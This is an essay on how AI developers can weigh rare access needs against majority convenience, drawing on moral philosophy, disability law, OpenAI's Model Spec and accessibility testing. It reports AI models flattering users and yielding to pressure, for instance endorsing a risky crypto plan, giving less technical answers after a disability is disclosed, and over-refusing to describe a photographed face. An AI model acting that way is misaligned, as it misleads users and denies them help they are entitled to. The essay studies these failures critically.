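A Jain who asks for a week of dinners without onions or potatoes has a minority value. He can eat these foods, but doing so would break a religious commitment, so he has a strong claim over the recipes he receives and almost none over anyone else's. A person who wants answers in rhyming couplets has only a taste, which counts as much as any equally strong taste. A man who wants the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact has a harmful wish. It deserves no weight, however much he cares, because granting it would endanger someone outside the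 conversation.

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether it reflects a taste or a need. Someone may write "Keep it under 50 words" because they like short answers, or because a brain injury has left them unable to read more at a time. However many people share the preference, a developer has to ask what the person would lose if the model refused and what other people would lose if it complied.

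In *How building with people who face barriers benefits everyone, especially during crises* (2026), Treviranus objects that majority rule puts trivial needs of the majority ahead of critical needs of minorities. Her objection is sound, but it depends on the minorities' needs being critical. A critical need that most people shared would deserve the same priority, though it would usually have enough votes already.

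### A second for millions, or a booking for a few

Philosophers disagree about how to weigh a grave loss to a few people against a small gain for many. Suppose a hotel chain's AI phone agent starts talking after a short silence. This saves most callers a second but cuts off 100 callers who stutter, so they can't book a room. The agent can't identify callers in advance, so it needs one setting for everyone. Say the saved second is worth 0.00001 to a caller and being able to book is worth 0.9.

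A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses. With the short pause, the 100 excluded callers lose 90 units of welfare in total. The other callers gain 50 if 5 million of them each save a second, and 100 if 10 million do, so the right setting depends on the number of callers. On this view nobody needs extra weight, because each excluded caller's loss already counts 90,000 times as much as a saved second. Pairwise comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so a developer who has only those may have to add weight to make up for it, but adding any more would count the same loss twice.

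Many people find it hard to accept that enough tiny gains can outweigh any loss. In *Comparing harms*, Norcross (1997) considers killing one innocent person to cure a vast number of headaches. He explains that a consequentialist would decide by asking which outcome is better overall. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that most people are already committed to such trades. They would prefer one death to five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five. They would also prefer five million people running that risk to the same people each having a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

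Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes a view that gives some people's losses extra weight. On his Priority View, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares being worse off to living high on a mountain, where people struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives below them. But the view leaves open how much more the worse off should count, and enough benefits to better-off people can still outweigh theirs. If the excluded callers' loss counts double, it comes to 180. The long pause is then the better choice with 10 million other callers, but not with 20 million.

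Parfit's view also needs a way to decide who is worse off. He imagines a disabled woman who needs a wheelchair but has other advantages that make her life better overall than an able-bodied person's. Her need may be more urgent, but the other person is worse off. Parfit thinks that putting urgent needs first is "not absurd", but he sets the idea aside because it could favor people who are already better off. Inclusive designers would presumably put urgent needs first, because a step blocks wheelchair users whether they are rich or poor.

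John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person would have to care about everyone, because they could turn out to be anyone. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls concluded that people would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off, which is the idea behind the maximin rule.

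The economist John Harsanyi, unlike Rawls, thought people behind the veil of ignorance would maximize average utility. With 10 million callers, each person behind the veil has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being cut off. The expected loss is 0.000009, slightly less than the value of the saved second, so they would choose to save the second. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that people behind the veil don't know the odds.

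Rawls's theory is hard to apply to access, however. He was writing about a society's main institutions, and he judged how well off people were by their share of goods such as income and opportunities. He also assumed that everyone's needs fell within a normal range and left disability for later, so his theory barely covers the people inclusive designers start with.

### Scanlon's trapped technician

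T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why some small benefits shouldn't count at all. In his best-known case, from 1998 and quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room with a mashed hand, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people were watching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so viewers can't combine their complaints, and no single viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's.

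This ban on pooling has its own bad results. The encyclopedia describes a case of Parfit's in which everyone will die at 30 without help. We could give one person 40 more years, or give that person and a million others five more years each. Comparing complaints one by one favors giving one person the 40 years, a conclusion Parfit considers clearly false.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now calls the ban a mistake. He accepts that numbers matter when the losses are alike, so a rescuer should save four people instead of three. But he still wouldn't count the viewers against Jones, because he thinks their enjoyment is irrelevant to whether the station should relieve Jones's agony. Their enjoyment would matter for scheduling routine maintenance, which the station should do when few people are watching. Similarly, the hotel could count callers when choosing between two greetings,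 but not when deciding whether people who stutter can book.

Scanlon admits he has no general account of when a benefit is relevant. A saved second seems too small, but Scanlon does count small burdens that can add up within one person's life. Someone who makes 20 such calls every day would lose about two hours a year to the longer pause. That loss is still minor compared with being unable to book, but the loss from a longer delay might not be.

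The table shows which pause each approach would choose. In the first three rows, the excluded callers are also the worst-off people affected.

| Callers who save a second | Utilitarian | Priority, double weight | Worst off first | Scanlon in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| 10 million | Short | Long | Long | Long |
| 20 million | Short | Short | Long | Long |
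| 20 million, excluded callers rich | Short | Short | Short | Long |

In the last row, the worst-off people are poorer callers, who gain a second. Only Scanlon's approach protects the excluded callers there, because it compares what people stand to lose in this decision instead of how their lives are going overall.

For most access needs, the choice of theory matters less than the table suggests. If one caller in 1,000 stuttered badly enough to be cut off, the utilitarian sum would favor the long pause by about 90 to 1. The other approaches would nearly always agree, although prioritizing the worst off can still fail people who are otherwise well off. The theories disagree mainly when a need is extremely rare or the convenience is substantial.

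Fried (2015) doubts that critics of adding up harms have a coherent way to judge risky conduct without adding up harms themselves. Her doubt is a serious problem for Scanlon's approach when anyone could be harmed. If every caller ran the same small risk of being cut off, each might reasonably accept it to save a second. But people who stutter already know they will almost certainly be cut off, and averaging their exclusion over all callers would treat it as a tiny risk for everyone.

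### Reasonable accommodation as a working test

Disability law resolves similar conflicts without a vote. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. Hotels and other businesses that serve the public have comparable duties. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats the denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination.

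A developer could turn this into three questions. Does the person need the change because of a disability? Does the change work? Would it burden the provider unduly, given the provider's resources?

A longer pause easily meets the test if it works, but callers who stutter would have to try it, since one extra second may not be enough. The hotel might offer text chat instead, and American law generally lets an employer choose between effective options even if the worker prefers another. But text chat wouldn't help a caller who also can't type. The hotel probably couldn't use cost as an excuse, because the setting costs almost nothing and the law compares any expense with the organization's means. The man who wants rhymes and the Jain both fail the test on need, although American employment law has a separate duty to accommodate religious practice.

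The test is useful to a model's maker because it depends on need and burden, however few people make the request. But a duty to accommodate usually starts when a particular person asks, whereas training shapes a model's behavior before anyone has asked. The test also gives only a yes or no, so a developer must still decide how heavily to weight a rater's choices. The burden it covers is mainly the provider's, so it offers little guidance when 10 million callers each lose a second, or about 116 days in total. And the duty falls more clearly on the hotel than on the company that made the hotel's model.

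### Limits that no vote should override

Developers can also exclude some matters from the weighing of preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should meet a fixed minimum standard whatever people prefer. A model should aim for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that standard, it can adapt to different values, such as individualism or duty to family.

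Popular values can fall below the floor. In one international survey, fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model fitted to such answers might help people arrange bribes. The estimate that 30 percent of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment is weaker evidence, because a global vote would defeat that minority view without any floor.

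A fixed limit differs from a very large weight because no benefit can justify an exception. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a model that exaggerates how well a treatment works so that patients will keep taking it. If developers trained the model only on health outcomes, it could learn to lie for the patients' own good. This matters to disabled people because others have often decided what they should know.

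Access is not one of the four commitments. Competence might include it, since Kazeev and Phan judge a response by whether it solves the user's problem. But a success rate averaged over all callers would hide the 100 who were cut off. A better floor might require that at least 95 percent of callers who stutter can book. The hotel could then choose the shortest pause that meets this requirement, so the majority's convenience would still count, but only after the floor was met.

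Whoever sets the limits may have the same blind spots as the majority. Kazeev and Phan answer a related objection, that their floor is a Western creation, by arguing that each part is judged against something other than opinion. For example, accuracy is judged against the facts and competence against outcomes. This works well for facts but less well for outcomes, because someone has to choose which ones to measure. Kazeev and Phan would choose them based on the user's own goal. But a developer who assumed that people who stutter want to sound fluent could still build a precise benchmark for the wrong goal.

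Kazeev and Phan's paper contains a small example of the problem. It allows models to follow local conventions, except for Imperial units, which it calls "an offense against science and common sense". This is probably a joke, but an American with a Fahrenheit oven would still need temperatures converted. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing the floor with reasons and letting affected communities challenge it. That would catch some mistakes, but only after people found each one and complained. Having people with access needs help write the floor could prevent more of them.

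### When one user's need is another's danger

Suppose a blind man can't read the leaflet in a box of painkillers, so he asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose. Someone considering an overdose might type the same question. Both could suffer serious harm, so neither person's interest is irrelevant, even under Scanlon's approach.

Kazeev and Phan's floor rules out a false answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model should answer. They note that refusing satisfies every constraint and sacrifices only competence. That loss is small for people who can read the box and much larger for the blind man, who may guess. The developer has to weigh how much the answer helps people take the drug safely against how much danger it adds. Giving the dose on the leaflet adds little danger, because anyone with the box and good sight can already read it. The model could give that dose, warn that other medicines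 may contain the same drug, and say where to get urgent help after taking too much. A question about how much would kill someone is different, since hardly anybody needs the answer to use the drug safely.

Some legitimate questions look alarming. A palliative care patient who has been prescribed far more than the usual dose of a drug may ask whether to take the next tablet. If the model simply called the dose dangerous, the patient might stop a treatment their doctor planned. The model can't check the prescription, but it can explain that prescribed doses sometimes exceed the usual limit and urge the patient to confirm this one with the pharmacist or care team before changing anything.

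Answering dose questions only for people who say they are blind would not make the chatbot safer, because anyone can say that. It would also force blind people to disclose a disability to get information that sighted people can read on the box.

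## Choosing and testing a model's default behavior

People whom a chatbot's default behavior doesn't suit may have to disclose a disability to change it. They also have to realize that the model could behave differently and work out how to make it do so. People whom the default suits don't have to do any of this. Suppose half of those who need another format realize they can have one, 60 percent of that half find out how, and 70 percent of those who find out are willing to say what they need. Only 21 percent of the people who need another format then get one (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7).

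Some people can't make the request. If the hotel's phone agent cuts off callers who stutter, it will also cut them off when they ask it to wait.

*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government consultation, notes that people have built many custom versions of ChatGPT for accessibility, but that these are unverified and may be hard to find. The opinion column *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* holds AI systems to the same standard as buildings, where a hidden or distant ramp is not acceptable.

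A company can also change the default for millions of people at once. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, includes two examples. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer long or bullet-heavy responses. On October 29, it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the second change affects only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after a user reaches the message limit. Most readers probably welcomed fewer bullets, but someone who uses them to keep her place had to notice the change and ask for them back. A Plus subscriber who needs fuller explanations may get shorter ones after reaching the limit.

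### Four designs

A fixed default is the easiest design to build and test, since everyone gets the same behavior. People it works badly for can't change it permanently, although in a chatbot they can ask for something different each time.

Sometimes a good fixed default is the only design that works, because the person with the need isn't the one talking to the model. Suppose a shop owner who uses a mouse asks a model to write the code for an order form that blind customers will later use. The owner has no reason to change an accessibility setting, may not know how to answer a question about screen readers, and gives the model no hint that some customers will be blind. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* warns that models are likely to write inaccessible code for mobile apps because so few existing apps are accessible. Models have become much better at coding since that prediction, but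 the 2026 count mentioned earlier found that most popular web pages still have accessibility flaws, so the risk is still plausible. Labeling the form's controls every time would be almost no burden on the owner.

A default that people can change in settings lets them state a need once and in their own terms. But those who need a setting have to find it, and the settings page may itself be unusable with a screen reader. *Accessibility Considerations* asks for privacy controls that are easy to understand and "readily apparent", which would be a sensible standard for format controls too.

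Asking users what they prefer can reach people who would never have looked for a setting, but it takes everyone a little time. For the train tickets, "Would you like this as text or as a table?" would be enough.

A model that infers needs from behavior or memory saves people the effort of asking, as long as it is right. Suppose 2 percent of users need plain text, and the model correctly classifies 95 percent of those who need it and 95 percent of those who don't. Among 10,000 users, it identifies 190 of the 200 who need plain text, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. So 72 percent of the people it adapts for didn't need the change.

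Inference also creates information that people may not want anyone to have. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* cites a system that screened web users for Parkinson's disease by their mouse movements. A company using such a system could track a person's disease before they were diagnosed, and a landlord or employer who obtained the result could use it against them. *Accessibility Considerations* adds that fixing a leak doesn't recover the information already exposed.

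### A rule for comparing costs

A developer choosing between two defaults can compare what each costs the average user. Suppose the current default for train tickets is a visual table. It fails 2 percent of users, and each of them loses 20 minutes finding out how to get text instead. Averaged over everybody, that is 24 seconds (0.02 × 1,200). The alternative, text with an optional table, costs the other 98 percent 10 seconds each, an average of 9.8 seconds. The numbers are invented, but the comparison works for any default. If p is the share of users whom the current default fails, L is what each of them loses, and c is what the alternative costs each of the others, the alternative is better when

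p × L > (1 − p) × c

With these values of L and c, the alternative is better as long as the current default fails more than one user in 121.

Now suppose that a quarter of the 2 percent never find the fix, and that each of them loses five hours over a year by struggling on or doing the job some other way. The average time lost with the visual table is then 108 seconds per user, of which 18 come from people who find the fix and 90 from people who never do. At that rate of loss per failure, the alternative is better even if the table fails only one user in 540.

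Developers can easily miss this lost time, because people who give up stop producing data. If they leave after two minutes and the developer counts only time spent in the product, they add 0.6 seconds to the average instead of 90. The average time lost to the table then appears to be 18.6 seconds, which is less than it would be if everyone had found the fix.

The result also depends on how often the alternative takes up the majority's time. If it takes them 10 seconds in each of 300 conversations a year, the average is 49 minutes per user, and the alternative is clearly worse. So asking users a question once and saving the answer may be worthwhile even when asking it in every conversation isn't.

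The next table compares the four designs. It assumes that 2 percent of users need text and that anyone left with the visual table loses five hours a year.

| Design | Further assumptions | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Nobody can change it | 360 seconds |
| Default with a setting | Three-quarters of those who need it find it, after 20 minutes | 108 seconds |
| Model that asks once | Everyone spends 10 seconds; one in ten who need text don't say so | 46 seconds |
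| Model that infers | Misses one in 20 who need text; misjudges one in 20 others, who lose a minute | 21 seconds |

Inference appears to take the least time because the calculation leaves out privacy and assumes a very accurate model. If the model missed 30 percent of the people who need text, the time would rise to about 111 seconds. Changing the default to text with an optional table does better than all four options, at 9.8 seconds. This is a reason to improve the default before adding settings or questions, though people at the margins differ too much for one default to suit them all.

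A developer shouldn't use the rule to decide whether to exclude someone. A need that affects one person in 1,000 falls below the one-in-540 threshold, so the rule would keep the visual table and leave that person without a usable answer. The developer should first apply a floor like the one proposed for the hotel, then use the rule to choose among the defaults that meet it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

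Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can override some defaults only explicitly, while context can be enough to override weaker ones, called guidelines.

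OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Many access needs concern length and format, so this should make it easier for a model to honor a request for plain text. But it leaves disabled users with less written guidance to cite when the usual format doesn't work for them, and they depend more on how well the model infers what each person needs.

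KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in German, describes the new rules on memory and context in OpenAI's Model Spec. The model should not use information about a person merely because it is available. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and it should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

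Suppose a blind woman writes "no tables" while comparing train tickets. Under these rules, GPT shouldn't assume that she never wants tables. This stops the model from building a profile out of stray remarks, but repeating the request in 300 conversations a year, at 10 seconds each, would take her 50 minutes. Under the Spec, GPT should also ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive, so it could ask her once whether to remember the request.

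The Spec also limits who sees what a user has told GPT. In its example, a woman has said that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same reasoning would apply to a user who has mentioned a disability.

KIberblick also reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. Disabled users have reason to wonder, because Upadhyay and colleagues found that models gave less technical answers after a user disclosed a disability. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

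Businesses that build products on GPT can set their own defaults. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and developers rank above users. If a rail company tells GPT to show every timetable as a table, GPT shouldn't drop the table just because a passenger seems to be blind. The passenger may then have to complain to the rail company, which might not know that its instruction caused the problem. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers. A conflict like this one would be a more useful example.

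Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model that relies on judgment may handle unforeseen needs better than one that follows rules. But a user can more easily show that a model broke a clear rule.

### Needs and pressure

A model that adapts to its users can also agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable." The company later found that users' stored memories had made the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect (quoted in Willison, 2025).

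Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can reflect many views across its users and still tell each user what they already believe. They wrote 198 short exchanges about subjects such as health, money and work. In each, the user made a debatable claim while asking for advice, then insisted on it without new evidence. In one illustration, a user plans to put his whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the model warns him against it. When he replies that the model is being too cautious, it endorses the plan.

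Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73 percent of the exchanges. GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of a subset of 100 exchanges. Three independent coders then judged why the models changed their answers.

| Model | Changed for a good reason | Gave way to pressure | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 62% | 27% |

The coders counted unclear cases as giving way, which probably raised that share. Companies have also released newer models since then. Vishwarupe and colleagues combine several judgments into a "Pluralistic Repair Score", but their figures are inconsistent. A response scores zero unless it acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses. Only 11.6 percent of Claude's second responses did this, so their average score could be at most 0.116, but the reported average is 0.21. The simpler counts in the table are therefore more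 reliable.

The models held firm most often on claims that someone could check, and least often on personal and professional matters. Anthropic's figures, which Willison quoted in May 2026, also vary by subject. Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

An access need usually concerns the form of an answer, while the users in this study wanted to change its substance. A model should switch to text at once when someone says they can't read a table, but if someone says "just confirm I'm right", it should keep its assessment unless they give it a reason to change. It shouldn't demand reasons for a change of format, because a user with a brain injury who keeps asking for shorter answers would then have to disclose the injury to get them.

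Changing the form of an answer can also change its substance. If a person who can read only 50 words at a time asks for a short answer about a medicine, a model that drops the warnings to meet the limit has changed the advice. The model could instead put the most important warning in the first 50 words and offer the rest in further short messages.

A model trained to resist pressure could also dismiss what disabled people know about themselves. Suppose a blind man says, with only his own experience as evidence, that light gives him migraines, and the model replies that this is impossible. Vishwarupe and colleagues recognize that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A strict coder might accept only published research, while a more permissive one would also accept lived experience. The permissive standard is better for claims about a person's own body, but it shouldn't extend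 to everything that person says about medicine.

The model can also err by overriding people for their own good. Mowshowitz quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user mentions a learning disability and then asks for full technical detail, the model should provide that detail, even if it predicts that a simpler version would suit the user better.

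### Who can challenge a default

Settings help only if the developer divides up people's needs sensibly. Suppose a chatbot has an "accessible answers" setting that replaces tables with text and also removes technical terms. A blind physicist needs the tables replaced but the technical terms kept. She can't get both unless the developer splits the setting in two.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls this kind of problem ontological flattening. It occurs when a developer turns a contested or context-dependent idea into a fixed category or measure, loses the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no real way to challenge the result. The physicist's case fits if the developer treats "accessible" as having one obvious meaning and has no process for revising that meaning. Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify, and finds this acceptable when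 the developer limits and explains the simplification's use, keeps a record of disagreement, and lets people seek changes.

One of Mushkani's examples shows how this can happen even after careful consultation. In a project on public spaces, participants suggested 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including accessibility and safety. The researchers collected 37,710 pairwise comparisons of images and used majority votes to train an image generator. In a later evaluation, people preferred its images more often than the original model's, but they frequently chose neither. Some may have been torn between criteria, and others may have felt that a picture couldn't show whether a place was accessible. A majority vote doesn't record either reason.

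Mushkani separates having a voice from having power. In a consultation, people can speak, but nobody has to reply. A right of appeal requires a named decision-maker to respond, and a right of veto lets people stop a release under agreed conditions. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the new Spec, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. That invitation by itself counts as consultation on Mushkani's scale.

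An appeal matters most when users can't change a default because it protects someone else. Suppose a model refuses to describe faces because the same ability could be used to identify strangers. A blind woman asks whether her sister is smiling in a wedding photograph, and the model refuses. Letting every user switch off the protection would be risky. But a decision-maker who had to answer her complaint might notice that the rule treats describing an expression the same as naming a stranger, and could allow only the first.

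Appeals may also leave disabled people doing unpaid work to repair a company's product, so Mushkani recommends paying participants and making the process accessible. The decision-maker can refuse a change that would put other people at risk, as long as they give reasons. The evidence for these proposals is thin. Mushkani drew on 11 expert interviews and three urban projects, and has not yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

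### Testing each group

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. In the account Willison quotes, the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

Average results can hide a small group's problems. Suppose 2 percent of users rely on screen readers, and an update lowers their success rate from 80 to 40 percent while raising everyone else's from 90 to 92 percent. The overall rate rises from 89.8 to 91.0 percent, so the update looks like an improvement unless the developer reports each group's results separately.

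Many developers summarize such results by the worst group's score, which can be low by chance when groups are small. Suppose ten groups of 20 testers each have a true success rate of 90 percent. The chance that at least one group will score 80 percent or lower is about 76 percent. A group in which 16 of 20 people succeed could have a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The developer should publish that range and test the lowest group again with new people before concluding that it is worse off.

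The same uncertainty affects the hotel's floor, which requires that at least 95 percent of callers who stutter can book. To be 95 percent confident of meeting it, the hotel would need to test the agent with 59 such callers and have all of them succeed. If one failed, it would need to test 93 in total.

In 2025, *Accessibility Considerations* called for benchmarks that would let developers check whether an AI system is unbiased enough to release. Developers could start with two studies described earlier, reusing Phutane and colleagues' comments to test how a model judges ableism and Upadhyay and colleagues' questions to test whether its answers get worse after a user mentions a disability. Neither test would measure whether a disabled person can use the answer.

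A benchmark also needs a right answer. Another of Mushkani's cases compared seven vision models' judgments of 100 urban scenes with those of 12 local people. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. But on some questions, the people disagreed with each other more than they would have by chance. A low score on those questions is weak evidence about the model, so a benchmark should report how much its human raters agreed.

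Testing a model's default requires prompts that don't mention the user's need. For example, a developer could ask for the web code for an order form 100 times without mentioning accessibility and 100 times with an explicit request for it, then have people try to complete each form using a keyboard and screen reader. If 40 forms from the first set work and 95 from the second do, the model can write accessible forms but usually doesn't unless someone asks. A test that used only explicit requests would miss the 60 failures in the first set.

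Disabled testers find problems that automatic checks overlook, but they can't always verify a model's answer alone. *Accessibility Considerations* gives the example of a model that describes a bus stop that isn't in the photograph. A blind tester might find the description clear and well organized and have no way of knowing that it is false. A sighted colleague should check the facts while the blind tester judges whether the description is useful.

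Disabled people should also help decide what counts as success. *The Three Praxes Framework* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on the social side of accessibility and found that researchers sometimes build tools to challenge existing norms, then judge the tools by how well they conform to those norms. For example, a developer might make a captioning tool for people who want to keep their stutter in the text, then lower its score for every repeated sound it transcribes.

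To test the default as a new user would encounter it, a developer can give disabled testers a fresh account and an ordinary task, such as buying a train ticket, without telling them that a text setting exists. The developer can then record how many testers find the setting, how long they take and how many give up, and use these measurements to replace the invented numbers in the cost rule. Some testers should be people who have never used the product or have stopped using it, because current users have already managed to tolerate the default or change it.
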